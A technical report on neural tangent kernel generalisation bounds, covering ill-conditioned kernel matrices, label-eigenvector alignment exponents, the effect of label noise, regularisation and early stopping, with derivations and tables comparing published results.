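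For a finite network, K = JJᵀ takes the place of H∞, and forming the product loses information that J still holds. Ameli, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws*, illustrate this with a J whose rows are (1, ε) and (1, 0). Here ε appears in the product only as ε², so if ε² is below the rounding error, the computed matrix is singular. The usual advice is to work with J directly, but this was impractical for the trained image classifiers they studied, whose Jacobians would fill hundreds of terabytes.

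The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of their kernel matrices was above 10¹². Converting a matrix from 64 to 32 bits could turn small eigenvalues negative, which makes a Cholesky factorisation fail and would subtract from the sum over eigenvectors. For MobileNet, a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST, they computed the determinant of the kernel matrix on 2,500 images at several precisions. The geometric mean eigenvalue implied by these determinants is about 3 times too high in 32 bits and about 230 times too high in 16 bits. Eigenvalues that are too large make the quadratic form too small, so such errors tend to make the bound look tighter than it is.

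The size of the kernel matrix is a separate obstacle. For a network with ten outputs, J has ten rows per image, so the kernel matrix for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10 has 500,000 rows and takes nearly a terabyte even in 32-bit precision. Ameli and colleagues needed 8.8 days to compute one determinant exactly. H∞ has one row per image and would need 20 gigabytes in double precision.

### Adding to the diagonal

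The usual remedy for an ill-conditioned kernel matrix is to add a small number s, often called jitter, to every diagonal entry (*Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines*, 2024). Jitter was not enough for that paper's low-precision training, and the paper advises against inverting the matrix directly.

Jitter keeps the computation from failing, but it raises every eigenvalue from λᵢ to λᵢ + s. This shrinks every term of the sum, especially those with the smallest eigenvalues. Suppose two of the 10,000 inputs are 0.001 radian apart and have opposite labels. The pair alone makes the main term at least 1.58. With s = 0.001, that lower limit falls to 0.59, so jitter can make a vacuous bound look informative.

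The new quantity has its own meaning:

yᵀ(H∞ + sI)⁻¹y = min over f of ‖f‖² + (1/s) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

The value computed with jitter is the best trade-off between a small norm and a close fit, and the function that achieves it does not interpolate. Theorem 5.1 is about a network that interpolates, so it does not apply to this value. However, if the main term exceeds 1 with jitter, it also exceeds 1 without it.

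### Randomising the labels

Arora and colleagues tested the complexity measure on the two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR from their training-speed experiment. They varied the share of random labels and compared the measure with the trained network's test error, recorded as both the average distance between prediction and label and the share of wrong answers. The measure and both errors rose with the share of random labels, and Arora and colleagues found that the measure almost matched the trend of the errors. It clearly separated true labels from random ones.

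This is a success for a number that involves no training, but the test is easy to pass. The test labels were randomised too, so with a share r of random labels even a perfect classifier would be wrong on r/2 of the test set, which accounts for part of the rise in test error. The measure has to rise as well, because random labels impose a lower bound on it. Other quantities that respond to random labels, such as the training time, would also have followed the trend. Because the inputs and the network stayed the same across all the runs on a dataset, the experiment can't show whether the measure ranks different datasets or architectures correctly.

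### When the sum stays small

To see how the measure behaves as n grows, consider a simple model in which the eigenvalues follow a power law, λᵢ = c n i^(−q) with q > 1, and the squared label projections are proportional to a power of the eigenvalues, (vᵢ·y)² = bλᵢᵃ. The exponent a describes how well the labels align with the kernel. For labels of ±1, the squared projections must sum to n, which fixes b.

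When a = 2, the sum of the squared eigenvalues grows like n², so b falls like 1/n. The quadratic form is b times the sum of the eigenvalues, or bn/2, which stays bounded, so the main term falls like 1/√n.

If a = 1, the eigenvalues must sum to n/b. They sum to n/2, so b = 2. Each eigenvector then contributes 2 to the quadratic form, which totals 2n, so the measure is 2 for every n and q. The bound is no better for these labels than for arbitrary labels on perpendicular inputs.

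Random labels correspond to a = 0. The quadratic form is then the sum of the 1/λᵢ, which grows like n^q, and the measure grows like n^((q−1)/2).

Between these cases, the measure falls with n if a > 1, and the quadratic form stays bounded if a > 1 + 1/q. The table gives the growth for q = 1.5.

| Exponent a | Quadratic form | Complexity measure | Change in the measure when n rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
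| 2 | constant | n^(−0.5) | falls to 0.32 of its value |
| 1.3 | n^0.55 | n^(−0.23) | falls to 0.60 |
| 1 | n | 2 | none |
| 0.7 | n^1.45 | n^0.23 | rises 1.7 times |
| 0 (random labels) | n^1.5 | n^0.25 | rises 1.8 times |

At a = 0.7 the measure grows almost as fast as for random labels, even though the labels align more with the eigenvectors that have larger eigenvalues. In that range the terms with the smallest eigenvalues dominate the sum, and rounding errors affect these eigenvalues most.

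### An exponent of 2 on small batches

Marreddy and Liu measured the exponent in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*. They used a network with five convolutional layers and a fully connected network with five hidden layers of 512 neurons. They split the CIFAR10 training set into 500 batches of 100 images, decomposed the kernel matrix of each batch, and averaged the squared label projections over the batches. Except at the top few eigenvalues, the squared projections grew as a power of the eigenvalue, with an exponent of about 2. The same pattern held during training, and on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and a ten-class subset of Tiny ImageNet.

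Their explanation starts from two inputs at a small angle θ. The small eigenvalue is proportional to θ, and the squared projection of the labels on its eigenvector is (y₁ − y₂)²/2. If the labels differ by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs, this squared projection is at most of order θ². Dividing it by the eigenvalue gives a contribution to the quadratic form of order at most θ, which vanishes as the inputs approach each other.

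This argument proves an upper limit on the projection, not the stated proportionality, because two equal labels give a projection of zero. For more than two inputs, Marreddy and Liu prove that if some pair is very close, at least one eigenvector behaves this way. The evidence for the trend across the rest of the spectrum comes from the experiments. Labels of ±1 satisfy the smoothness assumption only if no two inputs from opposite classes are close together.

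The exponent is different for the initial errors, the vector of starting outputs minus the labels. There the slope was about 1. A plausible reason is that the starting outputs of a wide network behave like a random draw whose covariance resembles K, and a random vector with covariance K has an average squared projection of λᵢ on vᵢ. From this slope they derive a formula for the training loss after t steps,

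loss ≈ (b/2) tr[(I − ηK)²ᵗK] = (b/2) Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ λᵢ,

with b now the constant for the errors. The formula weights each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the slowest directions hardly count. On subsets of 1,000 images, over 200 steps of gradient descent, it stayed close to the measured loss, while the guarantee based on λ_min was almost flat. If the eigenvalues follow a power law, the number of steps to reach a loss of ε is of order ε^(−q/(q−1)) log(1/ε)/η, with no λ_min in it.

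The theorem's assumptions are stronger than what the experiments show. The theorem requires every projection to be close to bλᵢ, whereas the plots show averages over 500 batches, and the top eigenvalues depart from the line. It also assumes a smooth network, but the experiments used ReLUs. The width condition still contains λ_min, raised to the power −(6L + 4) for L hidden layers. With five hidden layers, halving λ_min multiplies the required width by 17 billion. In Arora and colleagues' set-up, where the starting outputs are close to zero, the errors are the labels with the sign reversed, so an exponent of 2 would put K² in place of K in the formula.

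### Checking the generalisation theorem

Marreddy and Liu also use the exponent of 2 to simplify Arora and colleagues' bound. Substituting (vᵢ·y)² = bλᵢ² into the quadratic form gives b tr K, and they conclude that the test loss is at most of order tr K/n.

This step omits the bound's square root and overlooks that b depends on n. The result should be √(2b tr K/n). Read literally, the theorem's bound does not improve with more data, because tr H∞/n is ½ for every n when the inputs have unit length.

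Treating b correctly makes the result better than the one they state. The squared projections add up to n, so b = n/Σλᵢ², and the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. The main term becomes

√n / ‖H∞‖_F,

where ‖H∞‖_F² is that sum of squared entries. If the squared entries average 0.05, then 10,000 examples give 0.045, and the value falls like 1/√n. The top few eigenvalues, which do not follow the trend, do little harm, since an eigenvalue proportional to n can add at most a constant to the quadratic form. The weak point is the other end of the spectrum. The formula requires the exponent of 2 to hold down to the smallest eigenvalue of the full dataset, and Marreddy and Liu used batches of 100 precisely because small eigenvalues are hard to compute.

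### Smaller exponents on larger samples

Measurements on more data suggest the opposite. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) computed tangent kernels on several image datasets for ResNets, a family of deep convolutional networks, both randomly initialised and pretrained on ImageNet. They modelled the eigenvalues of the kernel over the whole population of images as i^(−1−γ), and the squared coefficients of the target along the corresponding eigenvectors as i^(−δ). In this report's notation, q = 1 + γ and a = (1 + γ + δ)/(1 + γ).

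Sample eigenvalues approach the population eigenvalues slowly, so the exponents were not read off a plot of one spectrum. γ was fitted to the growth of the average 1/λᵢ with n, and δ to the quadratic form with an added diagonal term, which is a legitimate use of jitter. The table converts these estimates, and its last column gives the growth that the model predicts for the measure.

| Dataset and network | Start | q | a | Growth of the measure when n rises tenfold |
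|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | random | 1.66 | 0.72 | 1.7 times |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | pretrained | 1.35 | 0.89 | 1.2 times |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-18 | random | 1.54 | 0.70 | 1.7 times |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-18 | pretrained | 1.27 | 0.93 | 1.1 times |
| CIFAR100, ResNet-34 | random | 1.48 | 0.69 | 1.7 times |
| CIFAR100, ResNet-34 | pretrained | 1.26 | 0.90 | 1.2 times |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | pretrained | 1.20 | 0.91 | 1.1 times |

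All the exponents are below 1, so a bound of this form gets worse as the dataset grows. Pretraining brings them closer to 1 even though it makes the eigenvalues decay more slowly. Alignment can also change within a single training run. Jiang, Cohen and Li (*Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, 2025) measure alignment as each eigenvector's share of the squared length of the label vector, and find that larger learning rates shift these shares towards the leading eigenvectors.

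The networks differ, so the gap between 2 and 0.7 may have several causes, but sample size is probably one. A batch of 100 images has only 100 eigenvectors, which mostly reflect the leading directions of the kernel. Wei and colleagues left even a dataset of 2,040 images out of their scaling experiments because they considered it too small. The quadratic form of a large dataset depends heavily on directions that a batch of 100 does not reach, so the smaller exponents are more relevant for judging the bound.

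### Targets that the bound covers

The quadratic form provably stays bounded for the linear and even-power targets that Arora and colleagues identified. Dropping all but one term of the power series of H∞ cannot lower the form. For labels α(β·x)ᵖ, keeping the term of degree p gives at most α²‖β‖²ᵖ divided by that term's coefficient, which is 1/4 for p = 1, 1/(2π) for p = 2 and 1/(12π) for p = 4.

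Sums of such functions include any quadratic target xᵀAx with a symmetric matrix A, because it is a weighted sum of squares. Its contribution to the bound is proportional to the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of A. The sums also include z arctan(z/2) with z = β·x and ‖β‖ at most 1. Arora and colleagues point out that an earlier theorem by Allen-Zhu and colleagues does not cover this function, because the theorem requires a series to converge even after z is multiplied by a large constant.

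Cubes and higher odd powers are missing for a reason that has nothing to do with the proof. For any number z, max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) = z. The network has no biases, so

f(x) − f(−x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ wᵣ·x,

which is linear in x. This holds for every setting of the weights, whether or not the kernel approximation is accurate. A network of this kind always computes a linear function plus an even one, so it can't represent (β·x)³ on the whole sphere. It can still fit cubic labels on a finite sample without opposite inputs, but the quadratic form then grows without limit as n increases. Appending a constant coordinate to every input before scaling it to length 1 restores the odd powers. The inner product ρ becomes (ρ + 1)/2, and the even powers of that contain every power of ρ.

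A bounded quadratic form does not mean a small one. On a sphere in d dimensions, β·x is typically about ‖β‖/√d, so a target α(β·x)ᵖ of typical size 1 needs α‖β‖ᵖ to be about d^(p/2). With the general estimate 3p|α|‖β‖ᵖ, the main term falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 18p²dᵖ. The individual coefficients give smaller thresholds of 8d, 4πd² and 24πd⁴. For d = 784, as for MNIST:

| Degree of the target | Examples needed, general estimate | Examples needed, individual coefficients | Coefficients in a general polynomial of this degree |
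|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,000 | 6,300 | 784 |
| 2 | 44 million | 7.7 million | 308,000 |
| 4 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2.8 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |

The last column counts terms of exactly that degree. Without noise, solving a linear system recovers a linear target from 784 examples in general position. The bound needs at least eight times as many examples to give any guarantee for a linear target, and about 25 times the number of quadratic terms for a quadratic one. It needs fewer examples for real images than for points spread evenly over a sphere. Real images vary mostly along a small number of directions, and a target that depends on those directions reaches size 1 with a much shorter β.

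## Handling label noise

A target function gives each input one correct label, but real labels contain mistakes. A small fraction of wrong labels makes the bound of Arora and colleagues vacuous at every sample size.

### A floor that more data does not lower

Let each label be yᵢ = gᵢ + εᵢ, where gᵢ is the value of a fixed function at xᵢ and the errors εᵢ are independent, with mean 0 and variance s². The cross terms average to zero, which leaves

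E[ yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y ] = gᵀ(H∞)⁻¹g + s² tr (H∞)⁻¹.

For a learnable target the first term stays bounded as n grows, but the second term does not. As with random labels, tr (H∞)⁻¹ is at least 2n, so the complexity measure has a root-mean-square value of at least 2s, however many examples there are. When n is large, the measure is also almost never well below 2s. Capping each 1/λᵢ at 4 still leaves a sum of at least 2n, because 4 and 1/λᵢ are both at least 4 − 4λᵢ, and the noise sum with capped weights stays close to its average when n is large.

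If each ±1 label is replaced, with probability p, by a fair coin flip, the average label at an input shrinks to 1 − p times the true one, so the variance is s² = 1 − (1 − p)². The floor 2s reaches 1 when (1 − p)² = ¾, or p ≈ 0.134. Only half of the coin flips change a label, so the bound is vacuous for any inputs once about 6.7% of labels are wrong.

| Share of coin flips p | Noise level s | Floor 2s | Error of a perfect classifier on labels with the same noise |
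|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.025 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| 0.134 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.067 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.10 |

If a fraction p of the labels is replaced by coin flips, an error of p/2 is unavoidable, so the bound should not fall to zero. But its floor grows like √p, and at p = 0.01 it is 56 times the unavoidable error.

The noise part is at least 2s, and it equals 2s only when the inputs are perpendicular. If the eigenvalues of H∞ decay like i^(−q), the noise part grows like n^((q−1)/2), as the whole measure does for random labels. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, q is d/(d − 1), so in 10 dimensions the noise part rises by about 14% for every tenfold increase in n.

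### Norms that grow with the noise

The problem is older than this bound. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, proved a more drastic version for the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), with inputs from a bounded region in d dimensions. Suppose that the inputs do not fully determine the labels. Then, with high probability, every function that classifies all the training examples correctly, and a fixed share of them by some margin, has a norm of at least

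A exp(B n^(1/d)),

where A and B are positive constants.

The proof uses the class of functions with norm at most R. A function that fits noisy labels has zero training loss, but its test loss cannot fall below a level set by the noise. A standard inequality bounds the gap between the two losses in terms of the capacity of the class divided by n, so the capacity must grow in proportion to n. For the Gaussian kernel, the capacity grows only like (log R)^d, so log R must grow at least like n^(1/d). Most norm-based bounds contain a power of the norm divided by a power of n, so they diverge as n grows.

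For random inputs on a sphere, 1/λ_min of H∞, and with it the quadratic form, grows at most like a power of n rather than exponentially. The likely reason is that the ReLU gives the kernel a kink where two inputs coincide, so a function can bend sharply around one wrong label with only a moderate increase in norm. Training times in Belkin and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this explanation. On MNIST, a Gaussian kernel took 20 passes over the data to fit the true labels and 873 to fit random ones. The Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖/σ), which also has a kink, took 4 and 7 passes respectively. The slower growth helps the generalisation bound little, because the bound divides the quadratic form only by n.

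A function with a large norm can still predict well. Belkin and colleagues drew 50-dimensional inputs from two well-separated classes and found that adding 1% label noise increased the norm of the fitted function more than tenfold, yet its test error stayed at about the lowest level any classifier could reach. Even with 80% of the labels corrupted, kernel classifiers that fitted every training label performed well above chance. They concluded that theory for such classifiers cannot rely on the norm, and exact formulas for the test error are a better tool when a model fits the noise. The alternative is to keep using the norm and prevent the model from fitting the noise.

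### Fitting only part of the labels

In the linearised model, interpolation fits every component vᵢ·y of the label vector. Independent noise adds s² on average to the square of each component, while a learnable target's signal lies mostly along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Leaving the small-eigenvalue components unfitted therefore loses little signal and avoids most of the error from fitting the noise.

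Penalising the distance from the starting weights does this, and so does stopping gradient descent early. In the table below, μ² is the strength of the penalty, and training time is the learning rate times the number of steps.

| Eigenvalue | Share fitted with the penalty, λ/(λ + μ²) | Share fitted by stopping at time 1/μ², 1 − exp(−λ/μ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 μ² | 99% | 100% |
| 10 μ² | 91% | 100% |
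| μ² | 50% | 63% |
| μ²/10 | 9% | 10% |
| μ²/100 | 1% | 1% |

### Penalising the distance from the start

Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, add (μ²/2)‖w − w₀‖² to the squared loss. If the network starts with zero outputs and stays close to its linearisation, training ends at

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + μ²I)⁻¹y,

where k(x) holds the kernel values between x and the training inputs, and y now includes the noise. This is kernel ridge regression. The added diagonal is the same one that serves as jitter in numerical work, but here it is part of the training objective, so the theory describes the network that comes out.

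They also propose a variant that leaves the weights unpenalised and gives each training example its own variable bᵢ, starting at zero. Training fits f(xᵢ) + μbᵢ to the label, and the bᵢ are dropped at test time. In the linearised model, the weights follow the same path as with the penalty. Both w − w₀ and b accumulate the same errors, so w − w₀ = Jᵀb/μ at every step. When f + μb fits the labels, (K + μ²I)b = μy, so f gives the ridge predictions and μb equals the part of the labels that the penalty would leave unfitted.

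Their bound concerns test error on clean labels. Write g for the clean training labels and Q = gᵀK⁻¹g for their quadratic form. The penalty leaves a share μ²/(λ + μ²) of each signal component unfitted, and the square of this share is at most μ²/(4λ), so the root-mean-square error from lost signal is at most (μ/2)√(Q/n). The noise that gets through adds at most 0.35 s/μ when tr K = n/2. The weights travel at most √Q + s√n/(2μ), and the Rademacher argument turns this distance into √(2Q/n) + 0.71 s/μ. Altogether,

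clean test error ≤ (μ/2 + √2) √(Q/n) + 1.06 s/μ + terms that vanish as n grows.

Hu and colleagues state the same bound without the numerical constants. For a linear target with ‖β‖ = 1, Q is at most 4. With 10,000 examples and s = 0.3, the best choice is μ ≈ 5.6, which gives a bound of 0.14, excluding the vanishing terms. The floor for the interpolating network is 0.6.

Handling label noise this way gives a slower rate. Hu and colleagues point out that μ can grow arbitrarily slowly, so the noise increases the bound only by a factor of order μ. But the term s/μ then also falls slowly. When Q stays bounded, balancing the two makes μ grow like n^(1/4) and the bound fall like n^(−1/4). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many examples instead of four.

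A second drawback is that this bound can't be computed in practice, because Q depends on the clean labels. Subtracting s² tr K⁻¹ from the noisy quadratic form would estimate Q, but in the example that means recovering a number below 4 from one above 1,800. A cruder bound can be computed from the training data alone. It says that the noisy test loss is at most the noisy training loss plus √(2/n) times the norm of f, plus the sampling term. If f is close to its ideal value of 1 − p times the true label, the ramp loss is p on the correct labels and 1 on the wrong ones, or about 1.5p on average. If coin flips replace 1% of the labels, that average is 0.015, compared with a floor of 0.28 for the interpolating network.

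When coin flips replace a share p of ±1 labels, Hu and colleagues' bound has the same form, with √p in place of s and an extra factor of 1/(1 − p) on the noise terms. λ_min does not appear separately in either version. It also no longer limits the training speed, because the penalty makes every component converge at a rate of at least μ². With a largest eigenvalue of 5,000 and μ ≈ 5.6, reducing the slowest component a hundredfold takes about 730 steps, compared with 2.3 million without the penalty when λ_min = 0.01. Hu and colleagues assume that the network is wide enough for the linearisation to hold, but do not derive the required width.

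Hu and colleagues' cleanest test of the theory used a wide two-layer network on two MNIST digits, 5 and 8. The penalty and the extra variables gave essentially the same test error at every noise level, far lower than that of plain gradient descent. Hu and colleagues also trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR10 after replacing a share of the training labels with other classes. With 60% of the labels wrong, training on the squared loss with early stopping reached a test accuracy of 78.7%, and training to the end with the extra variables reached 83.9%. They think this network had probably left the kernel regime, so the result supports the method but not the bound.

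### Splitting the spectrum at a cut-off

Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019), in *Overparameterization without Overfitting*, leave the loss unchanged and split the eigenvectors of K only in the analysis. They choose a cut-off α. The eigenvectors with eigenvalues above α² span the information space, and the rest span the nuisance space. They train with ordinary gradient descent and stop at time Γ/α² for some Γ ≥ 1, when the errors in the information space are at most exp(−Γ) times their initial size.

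Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. Write y_N for the part of the label vector in the nuisance space. Then the main terms of the bound on the classification error are

2‖y_N‖/√n + (C/√n) ( √( Σ (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ ) + (Γ/α)‖y_N‖ ),

where the sum runs only over eigenvalues above α², and C depends on the activation and the number of classes. The sum is the quadratic form without its small eigenvalues. If r eigenvalues lie above the cut-off, noise adds at most s²r/α² to it, instead of s² tr K⁻¹.

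This removes the growth caused by tiny eigenvalues, but label noise still puts a lower limit on the bound. The theorem measures error on labels with the same noise as the training labels, and the noise that the network leaves unfitted contributes to ‖y_N‖. With two classes, one-hot labels and a small information space, replacing a share p of the labels with coin flips makes the first term alone about 2√(p − p²/2), which reaches 1 at p ≈ 0.29. Noise has much less effect on error against the clean labels. A predictor that fits r components exactly and ignores the rest picks up a root-mean-square error of only s√(r/n) from the noise, or 0.04 for r = 50, n = 10,000 and s = 0.6.

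The width has to be at least of order

(Γ⁴/ζ⁴) (√n ‖X‖/α²)⁴ log n,

where ‖X‖² is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products of the inputs and ζ is a tolerance that adds about 12ζ to the bound. If the inputs all point in similar directions, ‖X‖² is of order n. A cut-off at a fixed fraction of n then makes the width grow only like log n, and Oymak and colleagues stress that small networks are therefore enough. The other factors are not small. Keeping 12ζ at 0.12 and 2exp(−Γ), another term in the bound, at 0.1 takes about 75 billion neurons for 10,000 examples, even with α² = √n‖X‖ and before unspecified constants.

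Lowering α² to λ_min makes the information space the whole space. The term ‖y_N‖ then vanishes, and the full quadratic form returns along with a width of order n²‖X‖⁴ log n/λ_min⁴. The choice of cut-off therefore determines whether λ_min matters. For example, when inputs lie in tight clusters and each cluster shrinks to a point, λ_min goes to zero, but the information space still contains all the signal as long as inputs in the same cluster share a label. For ten classes of one cluster each, about 100 examples and 10⁸ neurons are enough, up to constants and logarithms, and this width does not grow with n.

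Oymak and colleagues measured the split between the information and nuisance spaces on 9,999 images from three CIFAR10 classes, using a 20-layer ResNet and an information space of 50 dimensions out of about 30,000. At initialisation, with correct labels, the nuisance part was 0.69 times as long as the whole label vector, so the term 2‖y_N‖/√n alone would be 1.38. After training the fraction was 0.16, because the Jacobian had adapted to the labels. In another run they replaced half of the labels with wrong ones, and the test error fell until about epoch 100 and then rose steadily. During the rise, the test error in the information space stayed stable while the error in the nuisance space grew. The theorem covers a different network, but this one fits the noise in the order that the eigenvalues predict.

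### How early to stop

The best time to stop depends on how much signal remains unfitted and how much noise the network has already fitted. Theory for kernel methods describes these two quantities with a capacity condition and a source condition. Both concern the kernel's integral operator, whose eigenvalues ℓᵢ are the limits of the eigenvalues of K/n. Here γ is the capacity exponent, previously written s, not a margin.

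The capacity condition is

Σᵢ ℓᵢ/(ℓᵢ + τ) ≤ c τ^(−γ) for every threshold τ > 0,

with γ between 0 and 1. Each term is close to 1 if ℓᵢ is well above τ and close to 0 if it is well below, so the sum roughly counts the eigenvalues above τ. Eigenvalues that decay like i^(−q) give γ = 1/q. The condition always holds with γ = 1, because the eigenvalues have a finite sum.

The source condition says how smooth the target is from the point of view of the kernel. If cᵢ is the coefficient of the target on the i-th eigenfunction, it requires

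Σᵢ cᵢ²/ℓᵢ^(2β) to be finite.

A larger β means the target must have less weight on small eigenvalues. At β = ½ the sum is the target's squared norm in the kernel's function space, and a smaller β allows targets for which the quadratic form diverges even without label noise.

Average the loss over the examples and stop at time t. The components with ℓᵢ below about 1/t are still mostly unfitted, and the source condition limits their total squared size to order t^(−2β). About t^γ components lie above 1/t, and each lets in noise of size s²/n. The squared error against the noise-free target is therefore of order

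t^(−2β) + s² t^γ/n.

The two terms balance at t = n^(1/(2β+γ)), which gives a squared error of order n^(−2β/(2β+γ)), the optimal rate. For 10,000 examples, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| β | γ | Stopping time | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 1 | 464 | 0.046 |
| ½ | 1 | 100 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1 | 22 | 0.002 |
| 1 | ½ | 40 | 0.0006 |

Nobody knows β and γ for a real dataset, so in practice people choose the stopping time using a validation set. Noisy validation labels suffice. If a share p of the labels are replaced by coin flips, a classifier with clean error e has error p/2 + (1 − p)e. This increases with e, so the candidates keep the same ranking.

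*Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression* (Yang and Li, 2024) extends such rates to a two-layer ReLU network with biases, for targets in the kernel's function space. With early stopping, the network's squared error is of the same order as that of kernel regression. The result requires only that the inputs have a probability density on a bounded region, whereas earlier results of this kind needed inputs spread evenly over a sphere or some other restriction on their distribution. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the error falls like n^(−(d+1)/(2d+1)), or about n^(−0.52) for d = 10.

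### Optimal rates for deep networks

To reach the optimal rate with smooth activations and gradient descent, Zhou and colleagues need a width of order C^L d n^((2β+4)/(2β+γ)), where L is the number of hidden layers. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the ReLU, for which the width grows only polynomially with depth but much faster with n.

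The required width grows faster for the ReLU because of its kink. The kernel of a network of width m differs from its infinite-width limit by order m^(−1/2) for smooth activations, but the proof for the ReLU only gives m^(−1/6). The squared error therefore contains a factor of 1/m for smooth activations and 1/m^(1/3) for the ReLU, so a ReLU network needs the cube of the width needed with a smooth activation. For β = ½ and γ = 1, the widths are of order n^2.5 and n^7.5. With 10,000 examples, these are 10¹⁰ and 10³⁰ neurons per layer, before the factors for depth and input dimension.

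For smooth activations, stochastic gradient descent achieves the same rate with less computation, but it needs width n³ instead of n^2.5 in this case. Gradient descent takes about √n steps using all n examples, which is about a million per-example gradients when n is 10,000. Stochastic gradient descent takes about n steps using one example each, or about 10,000 gradients, with a learning rate of order 1/√n.

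The next table compares the widths, leaving out constants, logarithms, tolerances and failure probabilities. The entries for Zhou and colleagues use β = ½ and γ = 1.

| Result | Network and training | Width | Where λ_min appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | one hidden layer, ReLU, interpolates | n¹⁰/λ_min⁸ | width, initialisation and remainder |
| Hu and colleagues | any depth, penalty | assumed to be large enough | not separately |
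| Oymak and colleagues | one hidden layer, smooth, stopped early | (√n‖X‖/α²)⁴ | only if the cut-off is at λ_min |
| Zhou and colleagues, smooth | L hidden layers, stopped early | C^L d n^2.5 | nowhere |
| Zhou and colleagues, ReLU | L hidden layers, stopped early | the larger of L¹⁴n^7.5 and L²²d³n^3.5 | nowhere |

Both papers by Zhou and colleagues also require 2β + γ > 1, which is more restrictive than it looks. In the power-law model, where the eigenvalues decay like i^(−q) and the squared label projections are proportional to the a-th power of the eigenvalues, γ is 1/q and 2β can be anything below a − 1/q. So 2β + γ can be anything below a, and the condition amounts to a > 1. The complexity measure also falls as n grows only if a > 1. Wei and colleagues estimate that a is between 0.69 and 0.93 for tangent kernels on image datasets, so the theorems cover none of those cases. When a <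 1, the balancing time n^(1/a) is longer than n, while the proofs need the training time to stay below about n/log n. Training for that long would also mean fitting components with eigenvalues below 1/n from only n examples.

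## Comparing the bound with the actual test error

Every bound on the test error so far comes from an inequality, so a high value can mean either that the network predicts badly or that the proof is loose. Calculating the error exactly distinguishes the two cases. In *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Zhong (2022) did this for the linearised two-layer network on high-dimensional random inputs. In that setting, fitting every label, including the noise, can add very little to the test error.

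### Small eigenvalues as a built-in penalty

Montanari and Zhong draw the inputs uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions and train only the first layer, which has m neurons. They let n and d grow together, with n between d^k and d^(k+1) for some whole number k and not too close to either end. If the number of weights md exceeds n by a power of log(md), they prove that the kernel matrix splits into three parts:

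K = P + vI + Δ.

P is the kernel matrix of a polynomial kernel of degree k. It has no negative eigenvalues, and its rank is of order d^k, which is below n. Δ is a remainder whose eigenvalues all tend to zero. λ_min therefore tends to the constant v, which is the sum of the squared Hermite coefficients, from the k-th onwards, of the activation function's derivative. So v depends on the activation and on k but not on the labels.

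For the ReLU and k = 1, the power series of H∞ shows where the multiple of the identity comes from. An entry is ρ/4 plus terms in ρ², ρ⁴ and higher even powers, where ρ is the inner product of two unit-length inputs. On the diagonal ρ is 1 and the higher terms add up to ¼. Off the diagonal ρ is about 1/√d, so the higher terms are of order 1/d. Apart from a small constant that they add to every entry, they hardly affect the matrix while n is far below d². This leaves

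H∞ ≈ ¼G + ¼I,

where G is the matrix of inner products of the inputs. For 10,000 random inputs in 784 dimensions, 784 eigenvalues lie between about 1.9 and 5.5, and the other 9,216 lie between about 0.2 and 0.3. For k = 2 or 3 the limit v drops from 0.25 to 0.09.

The nonlinear terms do something different at a new input. A new input is nearly perpendicular to every training input, so only the linear term of the kernel matters there. Write g(x) for the inner products of x with the training inputs. The interpolating predictor k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y then becomes

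f(x) ≈ g(x)ᵀ(G + I)⁻¹y.

This is linear ridge regression with a penalty of 1, even though training included no penalty and the network fits every label exactly. Montanari and Zhong call the effect self-induced regularisation. In their simulations with 500-dimensional inputs, the test error of the linearised network closely matched that of ridge regression with the predicted penalty.

*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) describes the fitted function as a smooth linear part plus narrow spikes at the training inputs. At each training input, the spike makes up the difference between the ridge prediction and the label. A typical test input is not near any spike. The paper states the approximation for inputs with a general covariance that satisfy a concentration assumption, so they need not lie on a perfect sphere.

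### The bound and the error side by side

Montanari and Zhong also give the error in closed form. Take a linear target with a mean square of 1 and label noise of variance s², and let r = n/d and R = √(r² + 4). For the ReLU, the mean squared error against the true target tends to

½[1 − r + R − (r + 2)/R] + (s²/2)[(r + 2)/R − 1].

The first term is the error from the signal that the model misses, and the second is the error from the noise. For large r, they are about 1/r² and s²/r.

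The same approximation of H∞ gives the main term of Arora and colleagues' bound, so we can compare the bound with the test error. The table uses s = 0.5 and reports root-mean-square errors. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.12 against the noisy labels. The theorem assumes labels between −1 and 1, and rescaling the labels to fit this range would shrink every entry by the same factor.

| Examples per input dimension, n/d | Main term of the bound | Actual error, noisy labels | Actual error, true target |
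|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.94 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
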